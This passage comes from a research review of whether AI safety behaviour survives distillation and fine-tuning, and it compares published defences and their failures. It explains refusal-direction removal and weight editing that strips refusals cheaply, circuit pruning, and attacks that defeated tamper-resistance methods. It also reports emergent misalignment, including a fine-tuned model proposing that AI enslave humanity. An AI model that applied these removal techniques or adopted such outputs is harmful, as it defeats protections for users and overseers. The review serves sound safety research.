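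$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

In an invented example with two numbers per activation instead of thousands, $x=(2,1)$ and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The part of $x$ along $\hat r$ has length $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, and removing it leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no part along $\hat r$.

After this change, Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of harmful requests on HarmBench, up from 8.5%. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% without its default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. Adding the direction instead led to refusals of even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

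The models' other skills hardly changed. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal on MMLU (the broad exam), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods).

| Accuracy (%), before → after | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
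| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Some of that loss comes from imprecise removal methods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Removing their direction from Qwen2.5-14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 67.9, whereas removing the direction computed from averages lowered it to 63.3. Across seven models, their method reduced the loss by 40% on average. When an experiment finds that removing a safeguard also removes some skill, a better method may well preserve more of that skill.

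Wollschläger and colleagues also found that refusal is more complex than Arditi's title suggests. Models have cones of refusal directions, in which any mixture $\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots$ with no negative $\lambda$ controls refusals, and some directions work independently of one another. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates recognising harm from refusing, so a model can register a request as harmful and still comply. Having several routes to refusal may make refusals harder to remove completely, but it doesn't tie them to any skill.

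An imitator can make the removal permanent by subtracting $\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$ from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the activations. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost Arditi and colleagues less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. Imitators have their students' weights, so they could remove refusals this way even from a student that had inherited all of its teacher's. Refusals therefore fail the test of costly removal in the models Arditi and colleagues tested, though they caution that the result may not hold for the largest proprietary models.

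### Small circuits and shared neurons

Other researchers look for the components that produce refusals. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attached a switch to each neuron and each attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text). It then trained the switches to remove refusals by turning off as few components as possible, while preserving the model's other behaviour.

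In Llama-3.1-8B, turning off 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Compliance also rose from 7.9% to 81.5% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks that was not used to select those heads and neurons. The model lost 2.9 points on school mathematics and 5.5 points on MMLU.

The 5.5-point loss is too large to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that safety circuits are "orthogonal" to general ability. When they switched off only attention heads, they had to remove 8.89% of them, which lowered the MMLU score by 10.4 points and still left compliance at 60.2%. They also tested a safety circuit on its own, and with about 0.3% of the heads and 1.4% of the neurons, it gave no harmful answers to the first set of requests. But a model with so little left may get that score because it can't give a useful answer to anything.

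Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found much more overlap between safety and capability. They compared harmful requests with slightly reworded versions that models were sure to refuse, and picked out the neurons whose activity rose most. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 points and mathematics accuracy by 7.3 points.

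This is evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show that mathematical ability depends on safety. A neuron can serve several purposes, and switching it off damages all of them. Yan and colleagues chose neurons only because they were linked to refusing, whereas the search in *SafeSeek* was designed to preserve other abilities and reduced mathematical ability far less. Neurons whose activity changes a lot may also be more active in general than randomly chosen ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that circuits for different tasks often overlap substantially, so shared components don't imply a shared function.

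### How learning to reason weakens refusals

The most direct evidence of entanglement comes from training. Yan and colleagues tested whether reasoning caused the kind of safety erosion that Yong and Bach observed, or whether any training on such text would. When they fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, harmful answers rose by about 5 points. When they kept the problems but had the models only copy earlier text, the rate hardly changed (−0.05 points).

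The style of reasoning in the training data also mattered. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit a set of worked solutions into two versions, one that took mental shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without re-examining it, and one that avoided them. The shortcuts didn't make the answers wrong, and neither version contained anything harmful. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers rose by 22 points after training on the shortcut version and fell by 6 points after training on the other. The shortcuts increased harmful answers in all eight models, while the careful solutions reduced them in five. Mixtral's rate rose by 29 points even with the careful solutions.

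Yan and colleagues then measured whether learning mathematics takes over neurons that support refusals. Their score combines $\delta^-$, the drop in those neurons' activity on harmful requests, and $\delta^+$, the rise in their activity on mathematics:

$$\text{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta^-\delta^+}{\delta^-+\delta^+}$$

The score is high only if both changes are large. During training, it rose along with harmful answers in Qwen3-4B, with a correlation of 0.89 over eight checkpoints. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. But in OLMo2-1B, the correlation for random neurons was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.71 for safety neurons.

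Gains in skill and losses in safety don't always go together. When Yan and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, without any training, mathematics accuracy rose from 11.7% to 42.9% and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. Doing the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, from 7.4% to 14.1%, but mathematics accuracy stayed at about 42%.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* describes the coupling in terms of two directions in a model's activations. For two Qwen2.5 models, the researchers computed a safety direction from activations on 520 harmful prompts, each followed once by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. They computed a reasoning direction by subtracting activations on the model's own wrong attempts from activations on correct solutions. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two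 directions, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

From the early or middle layers onward, the similarity was consistently negative, averaging about −0.13. Moving 10 units along the reasoning direction therefore moves the model about 1.3 units away from refusing. The coupling is weak, and some of it may come from how the researchers built the reasoning direction. The correct solutions were the benchmarks' reference answers and the wrong ones were the model's own, so the direction also separates text the model wrote from text it didn't.

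The researchers next trained the models on 10,000 of DeepSeek's reasoning traces, with and without a penalty for moving along the safety direction:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2},\qquad d_\ell=(h_\ell^{\text{new}}-h_\ell^{\text{old}})\cdot\hat S_\ell$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ before or after training, $\hat S_\ell$ is the safety direction at that layer, $M$ is the set of penalised layers, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.5.

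| Qwen2.5 model | Harmful answers (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.0 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| 3B, trained | 20.3 | 28.6 | 5.8 |
| 3B, trained with penalty | 10.0 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B, before training | 13.3 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| 7B, trained | 25.3 | 35.7 | 10.8 |
| 7B, trained with penalty | 11.3 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

The penalty fully restored safety in both models. In the smaller one, penalising seven layers didn't help because the movement continued in other layers, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to 14.

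The experiment can't show that a model can gain a lot of skill without losing safety, because the training added little skill. With the penalty, both models scored lower on GPQA than before training. In the larger model, the penalty also discouraged the long reasoning that the traces demonstrate, so it may have protected refusals partly by stopping the model from learning.

The problem also didn't appear in every model tested. The researchers looked for cases where safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved, and found none in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

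A developer who wants safety to be inseparable from skill needs a student model to lose skill when it loses its safeguards. In these experiments, models instead lost safeguards while gaining skill, so an imitator who wants only to copy mathematical skill may remove refusals without intending to.

### No separate compartment for safety

Entanglement might still protect refusals if safety were spread throughout the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has a region of its own in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along the top $k$ of those directions:

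$$\tilde\Delta=P_k\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from fine-tuning and $P_k$ discards everything outside the chosen directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should preserve what the model learned from harmful answers but not what it learned about mathematics. In general, they preserved both better than random directions did.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions amplify helpful and harmful learning alike, but in their results for Llama-2 7B the directions mattered more for harm than for skill, although they contributed to both. Fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the model's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping half the possible directions preserved 52% of that rise if they were the top ones and 25% if they were random. For the gain in mathematics, the shares were 60% and 50%.

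The researchers also tried to remove harmful learning from models fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Cutting out the top directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical performance, so this method couldn't separate the two.

This is consistent with the work on refusal directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that particular directions can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute that any stable region contains only safety. The lack of such a region is a problem for anyone trying to protect safety during fine-tuning by isolating it, but much less of a problem for anyone trying to remove refusals, who needs only one direction that works in one model.

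### Bad code and broad character

A model's dispositions may be bound more closely to each other than to any skill. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

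This spread from narrow training to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur with secure code. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the work, reports that it also didn't occur when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Learning to write flawed code therefore wasn't enough to change the model's character. The model seems to have generalised from what the examples implied about someone who would put flaws into code without saying so.

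Later work found the same effect with bad medical advice, bad financial advice and risky extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, and the models' internal changes went back and forth both when the models were becoming more aligned and when they were becoming less aligned. The paper suggests that some of the effect may come from superficial features of the data, such as response length.

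If careless conduct in one area spreads to others, careful conduct might too. Kutasov and colleagues found something like this when training on ethical advice made Claude behave better in situations the advice didn't cover. A developer might therefore be able to give a student model a much broader disposition through a few visible habits in a teacher model's answers. But this ties one kind of conduct to another, not to capability, and the security-class experiment suggests that a model can have the same coding skill whether its conduct is careful or careless.

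### An architecture meant to bind them

If ordinary models don't make skill depend on safety, a developer might try to build one that does. Wei and Shu propose an architecture in which the model can reach a good answer only through a sequence of stable internal steps. If $h_t$ is the model's internal state at step $t$ and $x_t$ its input, three rules govern the next state:

$$b_t=\Psi(h_t,h_{t+1},x_t)\le B_t,\qquad L_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\alpha_\tau b_\tau,\qquad h_{t+1}\in\Omega_t=\Omega_0\setminus\Gamma(L_t)$$

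The first rule gives each step a burden $b_t$, which measures how destabilising the step is, and limits that burden to $B_t$. The second adds up the burdens so far, with weights $\alpha_\tau$, into a load $L_t$. The third removes more states $\Gamma(L_t)$ from the permitted set $\Omega_0$ as the load grows.

Suppose the limit is a burden of 5 per step. A single step with a burden of 8 is forbidden, but ten steps with a burden of 4 each are allowed. After those ten steps, the load is 40 (with every weight set to 1), and some states that were open at the start are closed. The training loss penalises the model for breaking these rules.

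Wei and Shu predict that a student trained only on such a teacher's outputs will be less capable, be less stable, or need a disproportionate hidden burden to keep up. They assume the architecture meets their coupling condition between capability and stability.

This hypothesis is untested. Wei and Shu report no experiments, and they withhold the burden function $\Psi$, the limits $B_t$ and the rule $\Gamma$ as proprietary. Without $\Psi$, nobody can tell whether a low burden is related to refusing harmful requests or acting cautiously. The third predicted outcome also makes the theory hard to refute. If a student matched the teacher in both capability and stability, a defender could still attribute its success to a burden that outsiders cannot calculate.

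Wei and Shu propose training an ordinary teacher and a constrained one on the same tasks, distilling matched students from each, and comparing the students. The test is reasonable, but it isn't obvious why the constrained teacher's students should do worse. Wei and Shu accept that in ordinary distillation a student doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's internal computation. Their rules restrict the teacher's states, but a student built without those rules could reach the same answers through a different computation.

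### Only the text reaches the student

Arguments for inseparability often leave out the fact that an outsider's student model receives only the teacher's text. Even if safety and capability were perfectly bound together inside the teacher, the student wouldn't receive the teacher's neurons or directions. It would build its own representations from the text.

Suppose two teachers, $A$ and $B$, give every possible answer the same probability, $p_A(y\mid q)=p_B(y\mid q)$ for every question $q$. In teacher $A$, removing refusals would ruin its mathematics. In teacher $B$, it would make no difference. For any student with weights $\theta$, the expected training loss is the same:

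$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_A}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_B}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\big]$$

Training on either teacher's answers therefore produces the same range of students, so the students can't reflect the difference between the teachers. This also holds for students that learn a teacher's steering direction, because they learn it from the words the direction led the teacher to choose.

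What the student builds also depends on its starting weights, which the imitator chooses. Training on DeepSeek's reasoning traces made Qwen2.5-7B give more harmful answers but didn't have that effect on Ministral 3 3B. A developer could therefore study its own model's circuits in detail and still not know how a student will store what it learns.

The developer controls how its traces reason, and the shortcut experiment suggests that this affects students' safety. The change in Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers differed by about 28 points between the two ways of writing the solutions. Careful reasoning in a teacher's traces might therefore help students keep the refusals they already have. To find out whether a student's skill and safety are bound together, researchers would have to remove the safety trait from the student itself and measure how much skill it loses.

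## Do safeguards survive further training by someone who does not want them?

Researchers have often tried to remove safeguards and measured how much skill the model lost, but mostly in open models that had their own safety training, not in student models that inherited a trait from another model. Refusals have survived poorly in these tests. Models that never learned a dangerous subject have resisted much better, but they lack knowledge of the subject, which is different from being cautious about it. Both kinds of protection are in one particular set of weights, and someone imitating the model can train a different one.

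### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method that trains a model to behave safely even after someone has attacked it, whereas most safety training considers only how the model behaves now. TAR is designed for attackers who can change the weights freely but have limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. It leaves out attackers with enough computing power to repeat much of the original training, since they could build an unsafe model of their own.

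TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats two steps:

1. In the inner loop, it copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, it measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

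$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term is the average harm left after attacks drawn from a varied set. The second preserves the model's skill by keeping it good at predicting harmless text $x$ and keeping its activations $h_\theta$ close to those of the model before this training, $h_{\theta_0}$. The two $\lambda$s set the balance. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\delta$. It computes the correction at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

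Suppose one model scores 26% on a test of dangerous knowledge before an attack and 65% after it, while another scores 30% before and 35% after. Ordinary safety training would favour the first model because it scores lower before the attack, while TAR would favour the second because it scores lower afterwards.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. When they instead made the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, the defence worked throughout the simulated attack.

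TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The results were measured with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

| Accuracy (%) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
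| Dangerous subject, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, before → after attacks | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
| TAR, before → after attacks | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 |
| Other subjects, no defence → TAR | 67.3 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 56.5 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

RMU's protection nearly disappeared under attack, while TAR's mostly held but lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 points. But these results are about knowledge, and TAR did little to protect refusals in its creators' own tests. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacked model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% without TAR, and its score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

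### Making removal destroy the skill

A developer might accept that attackers can remove a safeguard if doing so ruins the model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a modest version of this idea. They wanted a model that would give an attacker no head start on a harmful task, so that the attacker might as well begin from scratch. They define the head start as

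$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{f}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f}M\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

where $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, $f$ a way of fine-tuning, $M$ the resulting performance, $\theta$ the released weights and $\theta^r$ random ones. If the best fine-tuning reaches 80% from the released weights and 60% from random ones, the head start is 20 points. A self-destructing model should bring it to zero or below.

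Their training method also simulates the attacker in an inner loop, and TAR later built on it. They tried it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to stay good at recognising a person's profession while becoming useless for recognising their gender. Even with the best of 50 fine-tuning set-ups, it recognised gender only about as well as a model with random weights. Without the inner loop, the defence had no effect.

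Despite the name, nothing in this model self-destructs. The attacker fails at one task and the rest of the model still works. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make the destruction real with a method they call SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and let $g_b$ be the gradient on ordinary examples. SEAM trains the model until the two point in opposite directions. An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against $g_a$, and the loss on ordinary work becomes approximately

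$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b=L_b(\theta)+\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert$$

where the last step assumes exactly opposite gradients. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the step size is 0.01, each step toward harmful answers adds about 0.06 to the loss on ordinary work. SEAM also makes the harmful answers harder to learn in the first place, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way.

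Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and four other models on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They report that weak attacks left the models largely harmless and that strong ones made them collapse.

SEAM comes closest of these designs to the coupling condition, since it is meant to make a model lose skill when it loses safety. Two weaknesses follow from how it works. First, the formula describes a single small step from the released weights, and both gradients change as training continues, so it may not hold for later steps. Second, the trap responds to training on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues deliberately preserved the model's ability to learn legitimate tasks, so a developer who fine-tunes on mathematics may lose refusals without triggering the trap.

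Wang and colleagues describe two other 2025 designs with the same aim. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to repeat a fixed token. SDD makes good answers less likely as harmful training proceeds.

### What happened when others attacked

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions toward random noise. Its creators had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

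Their code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. They also reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, and every attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60% in at least one run. The TAR paper had reported two of the three as complete failures.

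An average over runs hides this problem, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had stopped some attacks because the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which disrupted training. When the attack began with smaller updates, it succeeded reliably. Training on harmless biology text also restored much of the dangerous knowledge, so the model had never lost it.

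A good safety claim is like the rating of a physical safe. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, any evidence that a safeguard is hard to remove applies only to certain attacks and a certain amount of effort.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against the same nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The attacks included harmless fine-tuning, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one that alters activations while the model runs. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer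 from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a separate, smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After the same kind of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. The attacked models lost little skill, so refusals in all 21 models fail the test that removing a safeguard should substantially reduce a model's skill.

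Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. SDD is one of the designs meant to ruin the attacked model, but the attackers found settings that left the model both harmful and capable. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The comparison did not include SEAM, so the only evidence for it comes from its creators' tests.

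The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A developer who is indifferent to safety and trains on slightly contaminated data more closely resembles this weaker attacker, so some defences could still help against carelessness. None of the tuned defences did much against the full-strength attack, which still produced harm scores of at least 0.82.

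### Broken models and misleading scores

TAR's low scores on dangerous subjects also looked better than they were. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on the latest TAR model for biology, with these results:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exam, MMLU (%) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming, HumanEval (%) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
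| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench (%) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI (%) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to simple questions like "What is microbiology?". On a multiple-choice test, a model that has lost dangerous knowledge and a model that can no longer answer properly both score near 25%, so an evaluator who used only that test would call the damaged model safe. Using TAR to block dangerous knowledge also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

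An earlier TAR model had the opposite problem. It scored near chance in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The standard test had failed to detect knowledge that the model still had.

Damage can make a model look dangerous too. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data sets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. After a Qwen model with 4 billion weights trained on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy on them rose from 78% to 87%, but the share of its answers to unsafe questions that a classifier labelled harmful also rose, from 27% to 49%. Models trained this way had learned to answer almost anything with a single letter or word,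 and the classifier often labelled such answers harmful. For example, it gave that label to a Llama model's reply of "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. That model had trained on true-or-false questions.

The choice of test can reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-weight Llama model looked safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are as well as how safe. They also found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and less common in later ones, so a single early measurement can exaggerate the lasting damage.

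Measurements of inherited dispositions need the same care. ManagerBench offers two options in every scenario, so a broken model that picks at random would avoid harm about half the time, more often than most of the students in *Imprinting* did. It would also pursue its goal in only about half of the control scenarios, compared with over 80% for those students, which would reveal the damage. Anyone who tests whether caution survives further training needs both rates and a separate test of skill.

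### Knowledge that was never there

TAR and RepNoise try to suppress knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. They removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data, and in another they had a small classifier check some of them first. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing.

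The filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, with no observed loss of unrelated skill. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

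This is the best evidence for a safeguard that is expensive to remove, although the expense has a limit. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many attackers could afford, and nobody has shown what a much longer attack would do. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

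Removing harmful abilities from a finished model may offer some of the same benefit. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compares pruned models, which have had selected weights deleted, with unpruned ones after fine-tuning both on the same harmless data. The harm score reached 0.300 in the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.036 in the pruned version. The advantage was smaller in larger models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

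### Distilling an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; a different Lee from the ThinkSafe author) show why suppressing a capability differs from lacking it. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two student models to match the oracle's full output probabilities on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

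Both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle after training, so neither seemed able to use Korean. When the researchers then trained them on Korean text, the student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster. The student that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle, which had no earlier training on Korean. The result was the same when the forbidden skill was multiplication and division and the permitted skill was addition and subtraction.

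A perfect oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress a skill in a model, then distilled that model into a student with random initial weights. The student learned the permitted skill and was much slower to relearn the forbidden one. The teacher still contained the forbidden skill, but its outputs no longer showed it, and the student learned only from those outputs.

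Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha=0$ the old model is intact, and at $\alpha=1$ nothing of it is left. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the forbidden skill harder to relearn, but the permitted one then took more training to restore. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. On Gemma-2-2B, the method also slowed relearning of weapons-related knowledge, but the model scored about 5% lower on MMLU.

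A company can therefore shape what a student model learns by leaving things out of the teacher's answers. If the teacher never reveals a dangerous procedure, the student can't copy it from the teacher's text. This protection doesn't depend on the student learning to refuse. But the student also can't copy safety behaviour that the text doesn't show, such as the teacher's resistance to bad openings or its response to a threat that never comes up.

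The protection is also limited because imitators usually start from an open model already trained on much of the internet. Their model is like the student that already knew Korean, which matched its teacher's inability almost perfectly but kept the skill. An outsider's student would probably show more of its existing knowledge, because nobody trains it to imitate ignorance of the forbidden subject. An imitator who wants general skill still gets it. Anthropic found that such copies can help with dangerous work even when the harvested answers contain little about it.

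Filtering training data can't remove a model's ability to act carelessly in the way it can remove a dangerous recipe. A recipe consists of facts, and a model that lacks them can't supply it. But careful and careless agents need largely the same knowledge. For example, an agent that knows how to delete a file can delete the wrong one. Filtering can still change which examples of conduct the model sees.

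### An imitator brings its own weights

TAR, SEAM and filtered training all protect a particular set of weights. In TAR's objective, the developer adjusts $\theta$ so that $\text{attack}(\theta)$ remains safe. Someone who trains a copy on the model's answers gets different weights, $\theta_S$, which the developer had no chance to adjust, and it is then $\text{attack}(\theta_S)$ that needs to remain safe.

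The two students of the English-only oracle gave nearly the same outputs but relearned Korean at very different speeds, so a model's outputs don't determine how it will respond to further training. A student could copy its teacher's behaviour perfectly and still have none of the teacher's tamper resistance.

Tamper resistance can still help indirectly, because an imitator starts from an existing model. If every capable open model had been trained without dangerous biology, as the filtered models were, students built on them would also start without that knowledge. But an imitator can choose the starting model that suits it best, so nearly all developers of strong open models would need to adopt the defence. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that restricting access to a model fails once an equally capable one is openly available. Filtering would also do nothing to make the students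 cautious.

A company that distils its own models has options it lacks when someone else trains a student on answers bought from it. It can choose the student's starting weights, suppress dangerous skills before distillation and apply tamper-resistant training afterwards. It can also release the student knowing roughly which attacks it has withstood.

### How inherited caution would fare

An imitator who has trained a cautious student will usually train it further. The most common next step is more SFT, often on another model's answers. Nobody has measured how much inherited caution remains after further training on ordinary coding or mathematics data. But in the distillation experiments, correct science answers made Qwen2.5 more cautious when the original Qwen3 teacher wrote them and less cautious when the original Mistral teacher did. Later training on ordinary answers from a less cautious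 model can therefore probably remove inherited caution, even if the imitator doesn't intend or notice it.

The only encouraging evidence on later training comes from preference optimisation, where part of the gap between students of different teachers remained after generic DPO. But that DPO pushed every student toward safety, so the result doesn't show that caution can survive training for something else. RL that rewards only task completion would be a harder test.

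Deliberate removal looks easy. Tang and Yen needed only 22 short endings to make their careless teacher, and it lost no measurable skill. They weren't testing tamper resistance, and the caution they removed came from the model's full training. But a disposition that a student picked up from a few thousand science answers would probably not be much harder to remove. The bilingual student also suggests this, since its earlier abilities were still easy to recover after its behaviour had been changed.

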